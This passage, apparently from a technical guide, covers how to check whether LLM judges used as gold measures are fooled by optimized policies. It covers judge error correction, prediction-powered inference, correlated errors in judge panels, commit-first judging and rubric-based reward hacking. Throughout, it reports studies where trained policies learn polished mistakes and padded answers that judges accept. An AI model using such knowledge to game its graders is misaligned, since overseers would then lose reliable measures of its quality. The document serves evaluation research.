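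A judge's error rates can differ between models even without optimization. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. When the judge's scores were corrected using one set of error rates for both models, Gemma's estimated accuracy was 33 points lower than Qwen's, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points lower. With separate error rates, the interval included the true difference but was very wide, from 64 points lower to 53 points higher, because the judge's discrimination on Gemma's answers was only 0.09.

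If the judge's discrimination clearly differs between the two policies, the tester can rule out shared error rates, but finding no clear difference isn't enough to justify assuming them. Fiedler found no statistically significant difference in Mistral Large's discrimination when it judged two models' answers to math questions. The models were nearly equal in accuracy, yet assuming shared error rates put Gemma about 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

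Fresh error rates don't help much when discrimination is low. Suppose the tester in Zhou's run estimated the final false-positive rate as 0.896 instead of 0.906, with everything else correct. The estimated accuracy would be 32% instead of 20%. If the tester estimated the rate as 0.916, the estimated accuracy would be 4%. Even with 1,000 labeled wrong answers, the standard error of that rate is about 0.9 points, so errors of this size would be common.

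### How many trusted labels this takes

Measuring the judge's error rates again requires trusted labels on the optimized policy's answers. If those answers are a random sample, the labels can be used to estimate the policy's accuracy directly, without the judge, and this is often the better use of them.

Suppose the tester wants to estimate the accuracy of Zhou's trained policy to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. Directly labeling a random sample of answers would take about 246 labels. Estimating the judge's error rates and then correcting its pass rate would take about 32,000 by Choi and colleagues' formula, even assuming unlimited free verdicts from the judge and the best possible split of labels between right and wrong answers. Before training, the same method would have needed about 2,700 labels, so the judge was a poor substitute for direct labeling even then.

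Better judges narrow the difference but often don't close it. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and calibrating them never beat using the same labels to evaluate the answers directly. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for calibration to do better.

#### Combining labels with the gold score

*Prediction-powered inference* uses both sources at once. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists with a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. In a stress test, the gold measure scores all of the optimized policy's answers and trusted labelers grade a random few of them. The estimate is

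average gold score on the unlabeled answers + average of (trusted label − gold score) on the labeled answers

If the gold measure passes 90% of 10,000 unlabeled answers, and passes 91% of 300 labeled answers of which the labelers approve 70%, the estimate is 90 − (91 − 70) = 69%. The 21-point correction is the gold measure's error on this policy's own answers, so the method doesn't assume that the error stayed constant during optimization. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, a poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The labeled answers must be a random sample, and the tester can't also use their labels to tune the gold measure. Each policy or checkpoint needs its own labels. The method treats these labels as correct, so if the policy's answers mislead the labelers, the estimate will be wrong in the same way.

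In its original form, the method can be less precise than the labels alone. For Zhou's trained policy it would need about a third more labels than direct labeling. An improved version, *PPI++* (2023), chooses how much weight to give the predictions, and is essentially never worse than the labels alone. With unlimited gold scores, it reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the gold score and the true label. For pass/fail verdicts,

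ρ² = discrimination² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / [pass rate × (1 − pass rate)]

Before training, Zhou's judge would have saved about 8% of the labels. After training it would have saved less than 1%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that ρ² can't exceed one half if a judge grades at least half of the answers correctly but is no more accurate than the model it grades. The judge can then at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many verdicts it gives and whatever unbiased method the tester uses to combine them. This limit matters most for new models that are better than any available judge.

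In practice, the savings were usually smaller. On a multiple-choice benchmark, pass/fail judging saved more than half of the labels only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the savings were below half for every model.

If a judge makes fewer mistakes than the policy, it may reduce the number of labels needed to less than half. A judge that makes half as many mistakes can reduce the number to a quarter at best. Tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one can therefore need fewer than half the labels.

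#### Detecting a gain

The number of labels needed also depends on the size of the gain. The tester has labelers grade both policies' answers to the same prompts, then compares the grades prompt by prompt. Suppose optimization corrects 15% of the answers and spoils 10%, a real gain of 5 points. By the standard formula, the tester needs about 780 prompts, or 1,560 labels, for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level. If optimization corrects 25% and spoils 5%, a gain of 20 points, about 50 prompts are enough. A large jump in the gold score therefore takes few labels to check. If the gold score rises 20 points but labelers see no improvement in 50 to 100 pairs, most of that gain was probably not real.

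Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much predictions can help with such before-and-after comparisons. The benefit depends on the correlation, across prompts, between the change in the gold score and the change in the true label, which can be very different from the correlation within each policy's answers. If the correlation between the changes is 0.5, using the gold measure reduces the 780 prompts by a quarter, to about 585. The tester can estimate this correlation roughly from a few dozen labeled pairs before committing the rest of the budget.

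The policy's stated confidence can also be used to get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into one group. The confidence doesn't have to be accurate, since random sampling within the groups keeps the estimate unbiased. But the grouping stops helping if training makes the policy confident about everything.

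### Tasks without known answers

Many things that safety metrics are meant to measure, such as whether advice is honest or a report is useful, have no answer key. Trusted labels can still estimate the gold error in these cases if the labelers have the time and material to judge well. Four other tests can expose a false gain, but none can prove that a gain is real.

#### Several levels of pressure

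The tester plots the gold score against the pressure and looks for warning signs like those in the Meta and Yale test, such as a sudden jump. This works only if exploitation changes the shape of the curve visibly. In another experiment by Zhou, a 1.7B Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then acted as judge to pick among them. With one program per problem, the judge passed about 47% of the programs, while 27% passed the hidden unit tests. When the judge picked the best of 16, its pass rate rose to about 88%, but only 29% of its choices passed the unit tests. Without the unit tests, the policy would have appeared to improve steadily under selection.

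Best-of-n selection has a practical advantage because the answers for every n come from one pool. Zhou graded each program once and then calculated the result for every smaller number of programs. A tester who pays for trusted labels can do the same, which makes it affordable to check whether quality peaks at a moderate n and then falls.

#### Blind reading of the highest-scoring outputs

If a policy exploits the gold measure, the evidence should be clearest in its highest-scoring outputs. The tester takes the 30 or so highest-scoring outputs from each policy, mixes them and removes the scores. Readers then write down what is good or bad about each output before they learn which policy wrote it. The starting policy's outputs are needed for comparison because any noisy measure overrates the outputs it ranks highest, even when no policy is exploiting it.

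Tidy answers with faulty arithmetic, like those in Zhou's experiment, can pass such a reading, so readers should check at least one important claim in each output against a source or by calculation. The test also gives little protection against persuasive writing if the readers are no better equipped than the raters Wen and colleagues studied.

#### Removing style

Judges often respond strongly to presentation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models as judges and measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, but a bias from answer order of at most 0.04. To measure how much of a gain comes from presentation, the tester has a separate model rewrite the starting policy's answers in the optimized policy's style without changing any claims, then scores them again. Suppose the starting policy scores 60, its restyled answers 68 and the optimized policy 72. Then style accounts for 8 of the 12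 points gained, and better content accounts for at most 4.

The rewriting is necessary because a judge's verdicts alone can't separate quality from style. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that if a judge prefers one set of answers, the comparison data are equally consistent with those answers being better and with the judge being biased toward their style. Trusted labels, or versions of the same answer in different styles, provide the information needed to distinguish these explanations.

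The model that restyles the answers may correct a mistake or introduce one, so the tester should run it on some answers with known faults and check that the faults remain. Presentation can also be part of what the gold measure is meant to capture, as in an explanation for patients. Instructing a judge to ignore style can overcorrect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that such corrections may turn moderate differences in quality into ties and hide a real improvement. A gain that survives restyling can still come from mistakes the judge accepts, such as a wrong sum, because changing the format does not expose them.

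#### Later outcomes

Some answers can be checked later against real outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true, whether users reported bugs in a program, or whether a customer wrote again because their problem wasn't solved. The policy can't easily influence these outcomes by making an answer sound better, and they are often closer to the target than any grader's opinion.

Outcomes also arrive late, and many depend on things other than the answer. A program may have no bug reports because nobody uses it. The hardest problem is selection, since outcomes exist only for answers that somebody acted on. If users act only on convincing answers, the tester never learns how the unconvincing ones would have turned out. The best remedy is to choose at random which policy answers each user and to count outcomes for all users, including those who ignored the advice. Where a bad answer could do harm,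 the tester may have to settle for harmless cases or past cases with known outcomes.

### From checkable tasks to the target task

The results on checkable tasks help only if the gold measure behaves similarly on the target task. In one respect it seems to, since wrong answers have fooled more than one kind of grader on more than one kind of problem. Policies have learned to produce convincing mistakes in math, and judges have selected such mistakes in programming. Human raters also accepted more wrong answers after policies were trained on reading questions and on programs.

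The size of a judge's error on one kind of task doesn't carry over to another. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large had a discrimination of 0.40 on Gemma's answers to math questions and 0.09 on its answers to biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B was a weak but usable judge of Zhou's math answers, but it could hardly judge programs. Under strict instructions it accepted 10% of the right programs and none of the wrong ones, and under more balanced instructions it accepted 97% of the right ones and 92% of the wrong ones. A tester who measured this judge's error rates on math and used them to correct its scores on programs would get meaningless results.

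In open-ended tasks, many different essays can be good, so no program can match them against a key, and quality is a matter of degree. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work. A judge may be easier to exploit on these tasks because it has less to check an answer against, but a policy may also have more room for real improvement. Existing experiments don't show which effect matters more.

A tester can strengthen the link by building checkable parts into the target task. A research report can include questions whose answers are in a sealed document, and a request for advice can depend on one fact that the tester knows. The gold measure should grade these items with the same instructions as the rest, and they should appear in the same format during optimization. Otherwise the policy may learn to exploit the gold measure on open-ended prompts while still answering the checkable ones honestly.

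If the gold measure accepts more mistakes on the checkable items, the tester has good reason to distrust the gain on the other items too. If it doesn't, the tester can conclude less, because the measure has passed only where its errors were easiest to find. The tester should then use the trusted labels on the open-ended answers that least resemble the checkable ones.

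## Making judges independent of one another and of the work they grade

A tester who finds that a judge accepts too many mistakes can add more judges and let them vote, or make the judge solve the task before it grades. A vote corrects one judge's mistake only if most of the others don't make it too. Solving the task first helps only if the judge reaches its own answer without relying on the one it is grading.

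### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose k judges make errors of similar size, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. At ρ = 0, one judge's error makes another's no more likely, and at ρ = 1 they always err together. The panel is then worth

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Averaging the scores of k independent judges divides the variance of the error by k. If the judges' errors have correlation ρ, averaging divides it only by the effective number of judges, which approaches 1/ρ as k grows. At a correlation of 0.25, even a thousand judges reduce the variance less than four independent judges would.

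Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors were among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Panels of five were already equivalent to 1.96 independent judges on average.

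The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same individual error rates on easy, medium and hard items but with independent votes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel did about as well as its best member, Qwen3-32B, which scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs where at least one judge dissented.

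Groups of ten people were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three datasets. Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from the hundred for each pair, not by following the same ten people across items. The comparison also favors people because their majority label was treated as correct, even when most of them made the same mistake.

Kohli tried combining the votes by weighting the judges by accuracy and by fitting the latent-class model of Dawid and Skene, but neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to the independent result on any dataset. Asking the judges to reason step by step made things slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.456.

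Later studies tried other judges and tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. Their main panel of ten judges used five small open-weight models, each with two prompt styles. They also tested three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to validate labels for e-commerce data.

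| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 on sentence pairs like Kohli's. The number depends on what the panel is for. When the aim was to reproduce the split in people's labels, rather than just match the correct label, the same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

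Later work supports Zhang and Martinez's finding that repeated votes by one model add little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on one benchmark, so any number of those votes is equivalent to at most 1.06 independent judges.

The effective number doesn't measure accuracy. The ten small models had a higher effective number than the three leading models, but on the same 400 pairs their majority vote was right 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the leading models, with ties counted as wrong.

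### Why accurate judges err together

The high correlation among the leading models fits a broader pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. Even after controlling for company, the more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched.

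Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Where one of them was most confidently wrong, LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, and for the other they did so 86.5% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time.

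Some of this overlap may come from the labels. A wrong label counts as an error for every judge that gave the right answer, so it makes the judges look more alike than they are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that random noise in the reference scores looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. The effect was small where researchers checked it. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their labels at random, the measured correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. On the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

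### Where a panel helps

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased toward any one family's answers.

Kohli's result is consistent with this, because Kohli compared the panel with its best member. A panel usually beats its average member, and a tester needs trusted labels to find out which member is best. Some panels beat even their best member. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its 21 members, although it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges.

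Afrin and Shihab tested panels under optimization pressure by having judges pick the best of 32 answers that a small model wrote to each of 120 math problems. Panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and they overrated their picks by less. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the judges had few good ones to choose from. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly picked better answers than the plain average.

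Which judges are on a panel can matter more than how many there are. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. But on the first dataset, the three leading models from different companies did better by themselves, at 93.3%.

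Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. On all four datasets, they found swaps that made the panel's errors more diverse and its majority vote slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked among the top six individually but were redundant, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A tester who copies this search should choose the panel on one set of trusted labels and measure it on another. In Kohli's data, the effective number settled after about 200 labeled items.

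If ten judges grade 100 pairs of answers, the sample size is still 100, because all ten votes on a pair depend on the same two answers. Hossain and colleagues analyzed repeated samples of 100 pairs both by counting every vote separately and by counting each pair once. For one category of prompts, the first method produced a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for the second. A tester who used the first method would have reported an unsupported gain in 28% of samples.

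### Why optimization finds the errors that judges share

These correlations describe ordinary answers, but optimization can make a panel's judges much less independent. Suppose a policy could learn nine tricks that each fool a different one of nine judges, and a tenth that fools them all. If the panel's score is the share of judges who approve, each of the nine tricks adds about 11 points to a bad answer's score, and the tenth adds 100. Under a majority vote, a trick that fools one judge adds nothing unless the other eight are split evenly. Training therefore rewards the tenth trick most. This can happen even if the panel is used only as the gold measure, as long as the tenth trick also fools the candidate metric used in training.

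Afrin and Shihab describe this by splitting each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. With J judges,

variance of the average error = variance of the shared part + (variance of the individual part)/J

Adding judges reduces the error specific to each judge but not the error they share. Disagreement between judges also reflects only the individual error, so a panel can agree closely while every member is wrong.

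They also calculated a limit on how far a panel will, on average, overrate the answer it picks from K candidates. For normally distributed errors that average zero for each prompt, the limit is √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the correlation is Kohli's 0.391. For nine judges, v is then 100/2.18, or about 46, and the limit is about 15 points for the best of 10 answers, 21 for the best of 100 and 25 for the best of 1,000. For the best of 100, the limit would be 10 points with nine independent judges and still 19 with an unlimited number of correlated ones.

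This calculation assumes that the answers keep coming from the same distribution, which is reasonable for best-of-n sampling. Training changes the distribution, which can make a panel accept more wrong answers. In Zhou's experiment, small models trained on their own verdicts, and a panel of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model accepted an answer only if all three approved. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers. Afterward, it accepted 65% on average over three runs and 55% in the run with the smallest effect. In that run, the strictest member alone accepted 57%, so requiring unanimity gained almost nothing. Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted after training, 117 were on problems where none of them had accepted the policy's earlier answer, so many of the shared mistakes were new.

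Zhou then used the panel's unanimous approval as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. A larger Qwen judge not used in the training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

### What no vote can reject

Zhou also gives a general argument that voting can't solve this problem. It rests on three assumptions.

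- Each wrong answer has some level of plausibility, and no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises.
- Among equally plausible answers, the judges decide independently.
- An extra approval never turns the panel's acceptance into a rejection, and the panel accepts an answer that every judge approves. Majority and unanimous votes both meet this condition.

We can model each judge as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and accepting an answer if the number is below the judge's probability of accepting it. If the answer becomes more plausible and the numbers stay the same, some rejections may become approvals but no approval becomes a rejection, so the panel's verdict can only change from reject to accept. No such voting rule can therefore become stricter as wrong answers become more convincing. If an answer is plausible enough that three independent judges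 each accept it 95% of the time, even a rule requiring a unanimous vote accepts it 86% of the time (0.95³).

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished, and each of three judges accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the polished ones. Each judge accepts half of the wrong answers overall, so judges with fully independent errors would unanimously accept 12.5%. If these judges' errors are independent only within each type of answer, they unanimously accept 36.5%, nearly all of them polished. If the policy learns to polish all its mistakes, that rises to 72.9%.

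The argument doesn't show that a policy will find mistakes that every judge considers plausible, so the measured results are still needed. The first assumption can also fail, because a judge that runs the program or looks up the source may reject a plausible answer. A panel that requires this judge's approval will reject the answer too.

Judges can also share unjustified doubts, and voting doesn't fix those either. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with rewards from strict LLM judges. On one set of questions, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The judges were especially doubtful about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training on the majority vote of five judges, the models refused to give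 at least 85% of the former capitals they had known. If such a panel were the gold measure, a policy would lose points for continuing to answer these questions correctly.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge with its own answer to a problem can reject a plausible mistake simply because it doesn't match that answer. Commit-first judging requires the judge to commit to an answer before seeing the work it grades.

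1. Give the judge the task and have it write its own answer in a fixed format.
2. Record that answer, so that the judge can't revise it later.
3. Compare the policy's answer with the recorded one, and accept it only if they match.

Zhou tested commit-first judging, in which the judge writes down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, on convincing mistakes that the policy had learned to make. When the judge was only told to solve each problem itself and reject when uncertain, its false-positive rate was still 0.719. Having to write down its answer first cut the rate to 0.012, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Hiding the policy's answer until the comparison gave about the same rate on the full test set, and the judge accepted 97% of the correct answers. Commit-first judging also restored a Llama judge's discrimination to 0.91 after it had fallen to 0.08.

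A judge that forms its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate is therefore

share of the policy's mistakes on which the judge is also wrong × chance that they then give the same wrong answer

The judge can't accept wrong answers at a higher rate than it gets problems wrong itself. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its limit was about 7%. A rate above the limit can show that a judge isn't independent. When the judge could see the policy's answer while solving the problems, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers, so it must often have been copying its answer from the policy.

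Math problems with numerical answers suit this method because two solvers who are both wrong seldom arrive at the same number. On multiple-choice questions, two wrong solvers agree much more often. If the judge is wrong on 30% of the questions the policy gets wrong, and in those cases picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, as in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, it accepts 18% of the policy's mistakes.

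Zhou's judge also had a big advantage over the policy, which had to answer in a short format and got only 21% of the problems right. In a stress test of a leading model, the available judge may be no better at the task than the policy. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the real key, which amounts to commit-first judging. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. If a policy overtakes its judge during a test, a commit-first gold score will understate the improvement.

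Zhou also used the hidden-answer version as the training reward. In three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas training on ordinary verdicts had raised the false-positive rate. The new reward kept wrong answers from inflating the policy's score, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

The method helped less with programs, since two correct programs can look different. When an 8-billion-parameter judge picked the best of 16 programs, its pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 38 points. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced this gap to 23 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points.

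### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Gozel found the same weakness with much stronger models, in the experiment that used the hidden checks described earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for four small tasks in 12 rounds of eight, and the two highest-scoring programs from each round seeded the next. Half of each program's score came from visible unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which used a judging template from DeepEval, a popular evaluation framework. Gozel counted a program as falsely approved if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden checks. The table gives the number of falsely approved programs, out of 96, in each of two runs.

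| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

The other two tasks were too easy to show anything, because Sonnet solved them from the first round.

On the interval task, programs had to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged intervals that do neither, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4). The ordinary judge found the line that caused this, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. In the commit-first condition, the judge recorded a correct solution, and programs with this fault no longer scored well.

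On the duration task, the judge's solution accepted malformed inputs it should have rejected and passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. One commit-first run ended with an average correctness of 0.667, the same as the judge's solution, while the evaluator's score was 0.99. The other run recovered to 0.958. With the ordinary judge, both runs ended with fully correct programs, so commit-first judging gave worse results on this task by either measure.

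A judge's low error rate across many tasks gives little protection on any one of them. If the judge's committed answer to a task is wrong, a policy can score well on that task by making the same mistake.

### Testing the judge on the task

A tester can check beforehand whether a judge can do the task itself. Gozel had each judge solve each task three times and ran the hidden checks on the solutions. This cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku solved the interval task every time and Opus only once. Neither solved the duration task, where commit-first judging backfired. Haiku was also the better ordinary judge on the interval task, falsely approving only 4 of 96 programs, so the more expensive judge isn't necessarily safer.

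Gozel concludes that this test predicts where commit-first judging is safe. The interval task supports that conclusion less well than the duration task does. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the good result there may have depended on a lucky commitment. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91% at 95% confidence. If a judge solved a task in 20 out of 20 attempts, the rate would be at least 83% at the same confidence level.

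Before the judge grades anything, the tester should also run the hidden checks on the exact solution the judge commits to. For tasks without such checks, the tester can only estimate the judge's ability from similar tasks that have them.

Testers who want commit-first judging have to set it up themselves. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks, and none used it. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the answer already in view, similar to the one that gave Zhou's judge a false-positive rate of 0.719.

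Gozel's experiment was small, and it used one model to write the programs and judges from only one developer. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, though the programs' scores and the hidden checks are public. The main conclusion, that a commit-first judge is only as good as its own answers, also follows from Zhou's limit on the false-positive rate, and Zhou's results for the smallest judge support it.

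For subjective work, committing to an answer in advance has no clear meaning. A judge can write its own essay before grading one, but a good essay doesn't have to resemble the judge's. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests, but leaves this to future work. If an open-ended task has checkable parts, the tester can have the judge answer those parts from the sources before reading the policy's answer, and grade the rest by other means.

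## Adding a stricter gold measure above the first

For open-ended tasks where a judge can't work out the answer in advance, a tester can check the gold measure against a stricter measure, and check that one against a still stricter one. Each layer costs more than the one below it, so it grades fewer answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, a cheap judge graded every training answer, while a gold judge that cost 20 times as much graded a separate set of answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to as much as 44 points during training.

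The study reads this as reward hacking, because a fixed bias in the gold judge can't make the gold score fall while the candidate score rises. It concedes that a gold judge whose errors change with the policy could do so. A third measure above the gold judge can expose some of these errors. If all three measures use the same scale, the change in the candidate score splits into four parts:

change in candidate score = change in target + change in (candidate − gold) + change in (gold − stricter measure) + change in (stricter measure − target)

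The tester can measure the two middle gaps, but the last gap stays unknown however many layers there are. A new layer is therefore only worth adding if it is closer to the target than the one below, and a more expensive layer isn't necessarily closer.

### Changing one thing at a time

A layer is easiest to interpret when it differs from the one below it in only one known way. Suppose the gold measure is a small model with a rubric, and the stricter measure is a group of experts who compare whole answers without a rubric. If the experts dislike the optimized policy's answers, the small model may have misapplied the rubric, the rubric may have left something out, or the experts may have spotted errors that no model would catch. Each cause needs a different fix. Adding a strong model with the same rubric between the two layers would separate the first cause from the others.

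*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, is a detailed example of this design. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using an LLM judge's rubric score as the reward. In each domain, they did one training run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong judge (gpt-oss-120b). They compared three layers.

| Layer | Judges | Rubric | What a gap from the layer below suggests |
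|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate metric | The training judge | Yes | |
| Gold measure | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | The same one | The training judge misapplied the rubric |
| Stricter measure | The same three models | None | The rubric rewards the wrong things |

The training judge and the panel graded the same answers with identical instructions, so only the models differed. The comparison between the panel with the rubric and the panel without it was less well controlled.

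### Mistakes by the training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. At each one they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning those it marked as met now but not at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

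If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points, and all three panel judges reject criteria worth 40 of those points, the rate is 40%.

| Domain | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

The rate showed no upward trend under the strong judge. Under the weak judge in medicine, it also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to a small policy.

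The exploitation rate can rise even if the training judge makes no more mistakes. Suppose the judge newly credits 60 criteria correctly and 40 wrongly between two checkpoints, a rate of 40%. If the policy later stops improving, the judge might newly credit 20 correctly and 40 wrongly, a rate of 67%. A tester should therefore report the number of wrong credits as well as the rate. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and ended at 0.36, so real gains had stopped. The training judge's score kept rising, which is better evidence of exploitation than the rate alone.

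The researchers also had a model sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might therefore help with either judge, though the study didn't test this.

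#### Is the panel really stricter?

The panel's verdicts are useful for correcting the training judge only if they are more accurate than the judge's own. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to a judge's performance on passes and on fails.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
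| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel rejection | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agrees with experts more often than the weak judge does, but no more often than the strong judge. The study calls its exploitation rates a conservative lower bound because they require all three panel judges to reject a criterion. The expert labels don't support that description for the strong judge. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct, particularly since the panel judges can make the same mistakes. The experts labeled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so their labels don't show how accurate the panel is on answers from an optimized policy.

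### Faults in the rubric

With the strong judge, the candidate score and the panel's score rose together, so a tester with only these two scores would probably have accepted the gain. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The preference reversed in this way on 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie.

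The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A policy that lists five symptoms when the rubric requires three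 will usually lose nothing if the extra two are irrelevant.

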